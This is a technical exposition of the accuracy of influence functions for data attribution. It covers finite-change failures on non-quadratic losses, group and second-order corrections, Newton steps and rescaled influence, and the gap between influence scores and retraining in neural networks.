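Least squares is an easy case for influence functions because its loss is quadratic. The curvature is the same at every value of the parameters, so a single factor, the leverage correction, turns the derivative into the exact effect of deleting an example. For most other losses, the curvature changes as the parameters move. A derivative taken at the trained parameters is then accurate only near them, and the size of that region can't be determined from the derivative alone.

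### What the implicit function theorem guarantees

The derivation of the influence formula differentiated the condition that the gradients balance at the minimum, $F(\theta,\varepsilon)=0$, where $F$ is the average training gradient plus $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of example $z$. This assumes that the minimum moves along a smooth path as $\varepsilon$, the added weight on $z$, changes. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, supplies the missing justification.

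The theorem needs three things:

1. The trained parameters $\hat\theta$ are a stationary point, so that $F(\hat\theta,0)=0$.
2. The Hessian $H$, which is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\theta$ at that point, is invertible.
3. The losses are smooth, with continuous second derivatives near $\hat\theta$.

Then, for every $\varepsilon$ in some interval around zero, the equation has exactly one solution $\theta(\varepsilon)$ close to $\hat\theta$. This solution varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$, and its derivative at zero is the influence function, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

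Each condition matters. If training stops early, the pulls don't cancel, so there is no balance to preserve. The loss $\theta^4/4$ has zero curvature at its minimum, $\theta=0$. An extra pull of strength $a$ moves that minimum by the cube root of $a$, so a pull of 0.001 moves it by 0.1, and the derivative of its position with respect to $a$ is infinite at $a=0$. The loss $|\theta|$ has a kink at its minimum. A pull weaker than 1 doesn't move the minimum at all, while a pull stronger than 1 sends it to infinity.

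The function $\theta^4/4$ is strictly convex, so strict convexity alone doesn't guarantee an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang also assume that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the curvature is above zero in every direction.

The theorem doesn't require convexity. It applies at any local minimum or saddle point with an invertible Hessian. But it provides only a slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ and an interval of unknown width. Removing an example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which may lie outside that interval.

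### A minimum that disappears

A model with one parameter is enough to show what can go wrong. Let its training loss be

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\theta^4}{4} - \frac{\theta^2}{2} + a\theta.$$

When $a=0$, the loss has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0. The last term puts extra weight $a$ on an example whose own loss is $\theta$, which pulls the parameter to the left.

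Suppose training ended at $\theta=1$. The gradient is $\theta^3-\theta+a$ and the second derivative is $3\theta^2-1$, which equals 2 at $\theta=1$. All three conditions hold. The slope of the response is therefore $-1/2$, so the linear prediction is $1-a/2$.

| Extra weight $a$ | Linear prediction | Actual position after the change | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 1.68 |
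| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.879 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.786 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | 0.810 | 0.630 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | −1.160 | 3.03 |

The right-hand valley gets shallower as $a$ grows, so each equal increase in $a$ moves its minimum further. A stationary point needs $a = \theta-\theta^3$, and for positive $\theta$ the expression $\theta-\theta^3$ never exceeds 0.385, its value at $\theta=0.577$. When the weight $a$ is above 0.385, the right-hand minimum no longer exists, and a parameter that follows the gradient downhill moves past 0 into the other valley. At $a=0.4$ the only minimum is at −1.160, nearly two units from the prediction.

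The derivative at $a=0$ is correct, but it doesn't show this jump. The quadratic loss $(\theta-1)^2+a\theta$ has the same minimum and curvature at $a=0$ as the two-valley loss, so it has the same influence function. But its minimum is at exactly $1-a/2$ for every $a$, so it moves without jumping.

In this example, the derivative tracks the local minimum that starts at 1, even though the left-hand valley is deeper for any positive $a$. A training procedure that always found the lowest minimum would jump from 1 to about −1 as soon as $a$ became positive, so the linear prediction would be wrong even at $a=0.01$.

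### Second-order terms and interactions

The natural repair is to keep more of the Taylor series. Give every training example its own extra weight $\varepsilon_i$. Near the trained model, the parameters are then

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \hat\theta + \sum_i \theta_i\,\varepsilon_i + \frac12\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j + \dots,$$

where $\theta_i=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is the influence function of example $i$. Differentiating the balance of pulls a second time gives

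$$\theta_{ij} = -H^{-1}\big(H_i\theta_j + H_j\theta_i + T[\theta_i,\theta_j]\big).$$

Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of example $i$'s own loss, and $T$ contains the third derivatives of the average training loss. The terms with $H_i$ and $H_j$ arise because removing one example changes the curvature that determines how far the parameters move when the other is removed. This also happens in least squares. The term with $T$ arises because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, which doesn't happen in least squares.

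If the output of interest is a function $f$ of the parameters, its second derivative with respect to two weights is

$$\nabla f^\top\theta_{ij} + \theta_i^\top H_f\,\theta_j,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. The added term comes from the curvature of the output itself.

Each of these terms involves a pair of examples, and when $i\ne j$ it is an interaction that no sum of individual scores contains. Interactions become more important as the removed group grows. Removing $k$ examples produces $k$ first-order terms, each of size about $1/n$, and $k^2$ second-order terms, each of size about $1/n^2$. The second-order part can therefore be negligible when removing one example from 50,000 but large when removing half the training set.

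For the two-valley loss, the example's loss is linear, so the changed-stiffness terms are zero and only the shifting curvature contributes. The prediction becomes $1-a/2-\tfrac38a^2$. This improves the estimate at $a=0.2$ from 0.900 to 0.885, against a true value of 0.879. At $a=0.4$ it gives 0.740, which is where the valley would be if it still existed. More terms wouldn't help there, because the series converges only up to $a=0.385$.

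A second-order term can mislead even when the minimum does not vanish. In the three-point regression, the change in slope from deleting the second and third points together differed from the sum of the two separate changes by −0.257. The second-order estimate of this interaction is +0.052, which has the wrong sign. The two points together have so much leverage that the series converges very slowly, with each term 13/14 of the one before.

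Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, applied a second-order correction to groups of training examples. They included the changed stiffness but dropped the third derivatives, which they assumed were small. They also kept the total weight of the data constant, as Hampel's mixture does, so reducing one group's weight raises the weight of the rest. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction almost always improved the correlation with retraining by over 40% when they removed more than 36% of the training set at random. It made little difference for small random groups. When they removed images from only one class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. In a small neural network, neither the first-order nor the second-order scores correlated significantly with retraining.

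### Impulse responses for non-linear systems

Engineers use an expansion of the same kind, the Volterra series, for systems that are only mildly non-linear. For an input $x(t)$ and output $y(t)$ it reads

$$y(t) = \int h_1(\tau)\,x(t-\tau)\,d\tau + \iint h_2(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x(t-\tau_1)\,x(t-\tau_2)\,d\tau_1\,d\tau_2 + \dots$$

The first kernel, $h_1$, plays the part of the impulse response. The second, $h_2$, describes how inputs at two different times combine.

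Suppose the leaking tank has a faulty gauge that reads the level plus a tenth of its square. One litre poured in now reads 1.1. One litre poured in an hour ago has shrunk to half a litre and reads 0.525. With both in the tank, the level is 1.5 and the gauge reads 1.725, but the separate readings add up to only 1.625. The extra 0.1 is the contribution of $h_2$. Single pulses can't reveal it, so an engineer has to test pairs of pulses at every separation to measure the whole second kernel.

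In training, $\theta_i$ corresponds to the first kernel and $\theta_{ij}$ to the second. If a system's behavior doesn't change over time, the second kernel needs only one number for each separation between pulses, but a training set needs one response for every pair of examples. For the 55,000 digits in Koh and Liang's experiment, that is about 1.5 billion pairs. Volterra series also share the limits of Taylor series. They suit systems in which the effect of past inputs fades and the inputs stay moderate. They can't describe a system that can settle into one of several states, such as the two-valley loss, where raising $a$ to 0.4 and then returning it to 0 leaves the parameter at −1 instead of 1.

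Economists who model recessions and recoveries meet similar behaviour. In 1996 the econometricians Gary Koop, Hashem Pesaran and Simon Potter proposed a generalised impulse response for non-linear models, without any series expansion. For a shock $v$ at time $t$ and a history $\omega$ of everything before it, the response after $h$ periods is a difference between two expected values:

$$GI(h,v,\omega) = E[\,Y_{t+h}\mid v,\omega\,] - E[\,Y_{t+h}\mid\omega\,].$$

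In a linear model, the response to a shock of size $v$ is $v$ times the response to a unit shock, regardless of the system's history, but in a non-linear model the response per unit of shock can depend on the shock's size and sign and on the state of the system when the shock arrives.

The two-valley loss shows all three kinds of dependence. Starting from $\theta=1$, a weight of 0.2 moves the parameter by −0.121 and a weight of 0.4 moves it by −2.160, so doubling the weight multiplies the response by about 18. A weight of −0.4 moves it by only +0.160. If training had ended at −1, a weight of 0.4 would move it by −0.160.

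Koop, Pesaran and Potter's definition requires simulating the model with each shock and each history of interest. For a trained network, the equivalent is to retrain it for every removal of training data. An impulse response saves this work only in a linear system, where one measurement gives the response to all other inputs.

### Removing groups from convex models

Convex losses have no separate local minima, so they are a fairer test of whether a derivative can predict the effect of a finite change. But removing training data can leave a convex loss with no minimum.

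The simplest logistic model has no inputs and one parameter $\theta$, and it predicts a 1 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose it is fitted to ten labels, eight 1s and two 0s. The summed loss is smallest when $p$ equals the share of 1s, so $p=0.8$ and $\theta=\log 4\approx1.386$. At this minimum, the gradient of each example's loss is $p$ minus its label, or −0.2 for a 1 and 0.8 for a 0, and each example contributes $p(1-p)=0.16$ to the Hessian of the summed loss.

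We can now compare influence with a Newton step, which updates the Hessian for the removed examples. For a removed set $T$, the two estimates of the change in the parameters are

$$\text{influence: } \Big(\sum_{\text{all } i} H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla L_i, \qquad \text{Newton step: } \Big(\sum_{i\notin T} H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla L_i.$$

| Labels removed | Influence | Newton step | Actual change in θ |
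|---|---|---|---|
| one 1 | −0.125 | −0.139 | −0.134 |
| four 1s | −0.500 | −0.833 | −0.693 |
| one 0 | +0.500 | +0.556 | +0.693 |
| both 0s | +1.000 | +1.250 | infinite |

With both 0s removed, every remaining label is a 1, so the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows and has no minimum. Yet both estimates are finite and unremarkable. In practice, a penalty on large parameters keeps $\theta$ finite, but the change in $\theta$ can still be far larger than predicted.

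The Newton step accounts for the changed stiffness to every order but ignores how the curvature changes as the parameters move. It is therefore exact in least squares, where the curvature is constant. In the two-valley loss, the extra weight leaves the Hessian at the starting point unchanged, so the Newton step is no more accurate than the influence estimate.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran the classic experiments on groups in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regressions, with a penalty on large parameters, on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples each, including hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training set, and they chose the groups to make the approximation fail. The examples in some groups shared a feature value or a class, those in others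 had similar gradients, and those in others all strongly influenced the same test point in the same direction.

The predicted effects were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and outputs. They also ranked naturally arising groups well. When Koh and colleagues grouped the examples in a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, the predicted effects had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effects of retraining.

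When removing a group was predicted to lower the test loss, however, the prediction did not reliably underestimate the drop. Curvature can explain this exception, since a loss that curves upward rises more and falls less than it would if it were linear.

Newton steps came much closer to the actual effects on most of the datasets, so most of the error came from changed stiffness and comparatively little from the shifting curvature. But Newton steps take a lot of computation, because each new group needs its own inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions reuse one inverse for all groups.

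Influence does not always rank groups well. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets on which the influence of a group and its Newton step have opposite signs. Even when a group consists of identical copies of one example, influence is too small by a factor that depends on how strongly the rest of the data constrains the model in that example's direction. If this factor is 1.1 for some groups and 10 for others, influence can rank them in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues left open why this rarely happened on real data.

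### How the errors scale

Earlier error bounds were too loose to explain why Newton steps do better. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace the looseness to an assumption that the loss is strongly convex everywhere, meaning that its curvature never drops below a fixed positive level. Logistic regression violates this, since $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero as the predictions become confident. Adding a penalty on large parameters keeps the curvature above a positive level, but the bounds grow with the inverse cube of the penalty's strength, and people use small penalties.

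Their replacement uses the loss only around the point where the Newton step lands. If the Hessian changes little along the step, the gradient at the landing point is at most some small number $C_h$. If the curvature also stays above $1/C_{\text{op}}$ throughout a ball of radius $r$ around that point, the loss rises in every direction beyond a distance of $C_hC_{\text{op}}$. So if $C_hC_{\text{op}}<r$, a minimum must lie within $C_hC_{\text{op}}$ of the landing point.

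We can try this on the two-valley loss. At $a=0.2$ the step lands at 0.9 and the curvature falls from 2 to 1.43 along the way, which gives $C_h=0.57\times0.1=0.057$. Within 0.05 of the landing point the curvature is at least 1.17. The theorem therefore guarantees a minimum within 0.049 of 0.9, and the true one is 0.021 away. At $a=0.4$ no radius satisfies the condition, which is correct because there is no minimum nearby. Unlike the derivative alone, this test can detect an unsafe prediction without retraining. For non-convex losses it proves only that a nearby minimum exists, and a training algorithm might still end up somewhere else.

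Rubinstein and Hopkins then worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ normally distributed features, when $k$ examples are removed. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distances between the parameter estimates are:

| Removed examples | Newton step to retrained model | Influence to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
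| Worst possible choice | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

When the right-hand entry is much larger than the middle one, it is approximately the error of the influence function. For random removals, the right-hand entry is $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$ times the middle one. This ratio is about 10 with $d=400$ features and $k=4$ removed examples. With 400 removed examples it is 2, and the influence function and the Newton step have errors of similar order. In the worst case, the Newton step is clearly more accurate only when $d$ is much larger than $k$.

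These absolute errors are more informative when compared with the size of the effect. Removing $k$ random examples moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the relative error of influence is of order $(k+d)/n$. Influence functions are therefore accurate only when the number of removals and the number of parameters are both small compared with the number of training examples.

The theorem assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt n$, which makes this relative error tiny. It is therefore proven only for cases where influence functions already work well and Newton steps work better. One of Koh and colleagues' datasets, with 1,800 images and 2,048 features, is far outside this range. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling beyond the range for random removals, and their experiments on synthetic data and film reviews, with up to tens of thousands of examples, fit the overall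 pattern.

### Rescaled influence functions

Newton steps lose the additivity that makes influence functions convenient. Without it, finding the most influential group of 100 examples is no longer a matter of taking the 100 highest scores. The rescaled influence function that Rubinstein and Hopkins introduced in 2025 is a compromise. It takes a separate Newton step for each removed example and adds up the results:

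$$\hat\theta_T \approx \hat\theta + \sum_{i\in T}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}H_j\Big)^{-1}\nabla L_i.$$

For logistic regression, this means dividing each influence score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage weighted by the variance of the prediction, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The same inverse Hessian still works for all examples. In the ten-label model every $h_i$ is 0.1, so the estimate for removing four 1s changes from −0.500 to −0.556, while the Newton step gives −0.833. Rescaling accounts for the curvature lost with each label, but not for how removing one label changes the effect of removing the other three.

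That omission matters less when there are many features, because the gradients of different examples then tend to point in nearly unrelated directions. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training set. Rescaled scores mostly matched both the Newton steps and the retrained models, though less well on the sound recordings, whereas plain influence was usually too small. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, plain influence also ranked the removed groups incorrectly, because how much it underestimated their effects depended on how the groups were chosen.

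This largely answers the question Koh and colleagues left open. If every example has a similar rescaling factor, influence scores are all too small by about the same proportion, which preserves their ranking. The ranking changes if the factors differ widely between groups.

A second factor improves the estimate for typical large random removals in a model with many features. Removing a random fifth of the data lowers the whole Hessian by about a fifth, so the same change in gradient moves the parameters 1.25 times as far. In their 2026 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$, and they prove that the result is about as close to retraining as a Newton step, under the same assumptions as before. The scores still add up within a group of a given size. The factor can overshoot for other removals. For the four 1s it gives −0.926, further from the true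 −0.693 than the plain influence estimate.

### Interaction and clustering corrections

Two corrections from 2026 aim at larger models, where separate Newton steps are impractical. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order change in the parameters and add only the curvature of the output. For a removed group $S$, the predicted change in the output is

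$$\frac1n\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S, \qquad u_S=\sum_{i\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L_i.$$

The added term is a sum of contributions, one for each pair of examples. When the output is a loss that curves upward, a pair's contribution is positive if the two examples move the model in similar directions and negative if they move it in opposing directions. In logistic regression, two similar inputs typically make a positive contribution if they have the same label and a negative one if their labels differ.

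They tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network called ResNet-9. They removed groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch and measured the average test loss. The correction had the highest rank correlation in all six cases. Its largest gain over plain influence was 0.67, in a setting where plain influence had done poorly. Adding Basu and colleagues' term made the estimates unstable. Heo and colleagues argue that in a non-convex model the trained parameters need not vary smoothly with the weights on the training examples, so the parameters' second derivative with respect to those weights is unreliable, whereas the test loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

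The correction for the output's curvature still ignores the change in stiffness, which can be the larger source of error in small models. Deleting the third point of the regression raised the squared error at that point by 7.85, while plain influence predicted a rise of 1.48. The correction increases the prediction only to 1.95. For an output that is linear in the parameters, such as the height of the fitted line, the correction is zero. Rank correlations would not reveal such errors of scale.

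The same pairwise term is useful for choosing data to add, because near-duplicates contribute little beyond the first. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool, to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B, penalising candidates that resembled those already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by plain influence. The method was best on five of the seven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing examples that resembled the task worked better.

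*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) accounts for part of the change in stiffness, or curvature, when examples are removed. A group's influence score is a sum, so two large effects can cancel and leave a total near zero. The method therefore splits the removed examples into clusters with similar predicted effects on the parameters, and scales each cluster's contribution by its own coefficient. The coefficients are chosen to minimise a quadratic approximation of the loss that subtracts the curvature of the removed examples. This amounts to a Newton step with an approximate Hessian, restricted to the directions the clusters provide. With two clusters there are only two directions, so the step takes far less computation than one over the full parameter space. *Clustered Influence Functions* (Badó and Fenech, 2026) also groups examples by their gradients, but does so for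 speed, storing one solution per cluster and reusing it for later queries.

Choi and colleagues compared predicted and reference changes in the loss on 100 test examples, using 100 random groups per model. For a logistic regression on images of dogs and fish with 30% of the data removed, two clusters raised the median $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.945. For ResNet-9 with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. They took the reference changes from the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining. This function gives the result of removing examples while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to those of the trained model. The scores therefore measure how well the correction follows a non-linear response near the trained network, and a network retrained without the same examples could end up much further away.

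## What influence functions compute in a trained network

A trained neural network rarely satisfies the conditions behind the influence formula. Practitioners therefore modify the formula so they can compute it, and each modification changes the counterfactual that the score describes. When one training example is removed, these changes make the score differ from the result of retraining more than the use of a derivative does.

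### Where the textbook formula breaks down

The problems appear even in a network with two weights, which multiplies its input $x$ by $u$ and then by $v$ to predict $uvx$. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the example perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), so the minima form a curve and the loss is flat along it. At (1, 1) the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the loss's curvatures along two perpendicular directions, are 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue means the Hessian has no inverse.

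Now suppose that training stops early, at $u = v = 0.5$, where the prediction is only 0.25. The Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. The negative curvature lies in the direction that raises both weights together, which is exactly where the example pulls. The influence formula divides the pull by the curvature, so the sign flips. According to the formula, extra weight on the example would lower both weights and move the prediction away from its target.

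Large networks have the same problems. They often have more parameters than training examples, which leaves many equally good minima. People also stop training them early to save computation or avoid overfitting.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix

A common repair replaces the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. Let $\Psi_i$ contain the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters. Let $g_{ik}$ be the slope of that example's loss in output $k$, and $B_i$ the loss's second derivatives with respect to the outputs. The chain rule then splits the Hessian in two:

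$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \Psi_i^\top B_i \Psi_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k g_{ik}\,\nabla^2 f_{ik}}_{R}.$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ contains the curvature of the loss, while $R$ contains the curvature of the network. Dropping $R$ amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers), $G$ never has a negative eigenvalue. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), all four entries of $G$ are 0.25 and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, so the formula gives the right direction again.

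*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes when dropping $R$ is harmless. If the network fits every example almost perfectly, the slopes $g_{ik}$ are close to zero, so $R$ nearly vanishes. In very wide networks, the second derivatives $\nabla^2 f_{ik}$ are small. In a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, $R$ contains no curvature within a layer but can still link different layers. The two-weight network has the same pattern, with zeros on the diagonal of $R$ and −0.75 off it.

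### Damping

The Gauss–Newton matrix can still have zero eigenvalues, so practitioners damp it by adding a small positive constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. On the beaded string, this is like tying each bead to its current position with a weak spring. A bead connected to nothing else would fall without limit under any weight, but the spring limits its sag to $1/\lambda$ per unit of weight, which depends only on the spring's stiffness.

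In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, damping of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the predicted movement by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, this leaves 99.9% of the movement where the curvature is 1, half where it is 0.001, and 1% where it is 0.00001.

The damped formula therefore gives the derivative for a different retraining problem, one that adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters $\theta^s$.

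### Approximate inverses

Koh and Liang avoided inverting the matrix by using a geometric series like the one for leverage. It finds the inverse's product with a vector $v$ by repeated multiplication:

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v = \alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha G-\alpha\lambda I)^j\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The series converges fast in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $J$ terms acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 terms, the extra damping is 0.01, so a user who chose $\lambda = 0.001$ really has eleven times as much.

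The main alternative, K-FAC, simplifies the matrix by ignoring curvature between layers. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so two small matrices can replace one huge one. One layer of the language model GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or about 2.4 million weights. Its exact curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have 10 million between them. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. Both methods are fast, but more computation can't remove the errors from their assumptions, whereas the series approaches the exact answer as it runs longer.

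### The fragility finding

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence scores with retraining on networks of increasing size. The first network, an iris flower classifier, was small enough for its exact Hessian to be computed. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell as the network got deeper, and it dropped from 0.82 to 0.56 as the layers widened from 8 neurons to 50.

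For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much larger image network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images tried. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the VGG13 network reached 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it.

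Basu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to linearisation, because the deeper networks had higher curvature and a larger gap between predicted and actual parameter changes. But that gap includes every difference between the formula and retraining, and the experimental details suggest another cause. To measure the effect of deleting an example, they trained the already trained network a little further without it, for about 6% of the original steps in the larger networks. Two more passes through all the ImageNet data, with nothing deleted, changed the model's loss on one test image by 0.679, which makes the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million hard to detect.

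In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating influence functions. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper traced part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation.

### Five steps from retraining to the influence score

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the possible causes. They started from full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the score that practitioners compute. Each change contributes one part of the total disagreement:

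1. The warm-start gap comes from starting the retraining at the trained parameters instead of the original initial ones.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty, which holds the parameters near their trained values.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training objective with one that the trained parameters already minimise, even if training stopped early.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
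5. The solver error comes from computing the answer with a truncated series instead of an exact inverse.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they are differences between the answers to different questions. Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors into the answer to a fixed question.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how large the warm-start gap can be. It has two training examples, both with target 1, and predicts $a$ for the first and $b$ for the second. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). If we delete the second example and retrain, $b$ stays wherever it started, because the remaining example doesn't depend on it. Deleting the example therefore changes $b$ by −1 if we retrain from (0, 0) and by 0 if we retrain from (1, 1). The influence score is also 0, because the loss gradient is zero on an example that the model fits perfectly.

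The non-convergence gap appears in the three-point regression if training stops after one step, when the slope is 0.821. Deleting the third point and training to convergence raises the slope to 1, a change of +0.179, even though that point had been pulling the slope up. The slope rises because of the extra training, which would have raised it to 1.643 with all three points. The deletion itself therefore lowers the slope by 0.643.

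### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three changes, the remaining target is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, which Bae and colleagues introduced and Choi and colleagues later used in place of retraining. Writing $f_i(\theta)$ for the network's output on training input $i$, the PBRF for removing example $z$ is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \frac1n L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

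The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training set. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output $y$ lies above the tangent drawn at the old output $y^s$:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

For squared error this is $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, which does not contain the training target. For cross-entropy, the term has the same effect as training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. In both cases the trained network already minimizes the first term, so further training on that term alone would change nothing. The second term subtracts the loss on the deleted example, and the third is the damping penalty.

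If we linearise this problem, its solution is exactly the influence formula with a Gauss–Newton matrix and damping.

In the three-point regression without damping, the PBRF agrees with the leave-one-out effect of −0.643 if training has converged. At the early stopping point of 0.821, the PBRF gives −2.121. The third point's residual is 3.3 times as large there, so subtracting its loss has 3.3 times the effect. No training run on the other two points would produce that change. The PBRF is well defined for any trained network, but the change it gives can be far from the change retraining would produce.

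### What 20 deletions showed

For each network, Bae and colleagues chose 20 training examples at random and deleted them one at a time. For every deletion they ran each version of the problem. One version, cold-start retraining, began from the original initial parameters, used the same order of examples for the length of the original run, and then continued for half as long again. They measured each part of the disagreement as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set.

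| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
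| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

A multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers. The distances can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the networks have different outputs. In every network, the linearisation error was far smaller than the warm-start and non-convergence gaps. In the Transformer, a small language model, it was well above zero but still about a sixth of the smallest gap.

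The effect of deleting one example may itself be tiny, so an absolute distance near zero doesn't prove that the linear prediction was good. The correlations are better evidence. Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes under three targets, using networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the rank correlation.

| Target | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
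|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55, 0.01 | −0.19, 0.12 | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Retraining from trained parameters | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.02, 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.76 |

A cautious reading of the perceptron results is that the scores were unrelated to retraining from scratch but closely related to the PBRF. The figure of −0.55 does not show that influence functions reliably predict the opposite of retraining. It rests on 20 deletions, and the rank correlation for the same deletions is 0.01, so a few extreme values probably produced it. Another table in the paper, for what appears to be the same network, gives −0.10.

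Much of the mismatch came from extra training. Bae and colleagues also trained the networks further with and without the deleted example and took the difference, as in the three-point regression above. This raised the ordinary correlation with the influence scores from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, and from 0.44 to 0.92 on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings. These runs used the Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Continued training also helps explain the low correlations in the fragility finding. The warm-start gap can't account for them, because Basu and colleagues had retrained from the trained parameters.

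Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". That is a fair description of the results, but they defined that question, the PBRF, to match what influence functions compute. The PBRF includes the damping and the fixed predictions that practitioners had introduced for convenience, so only linearisation and solver error could separate it from the influence score. The PBRF is useful for some tasks. When Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training examples, both the PBRF and influence scores helped to find the bad labels. But someone who wants to know what a network would have done without a document is asking about retraining, and a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF is little help in answering that.

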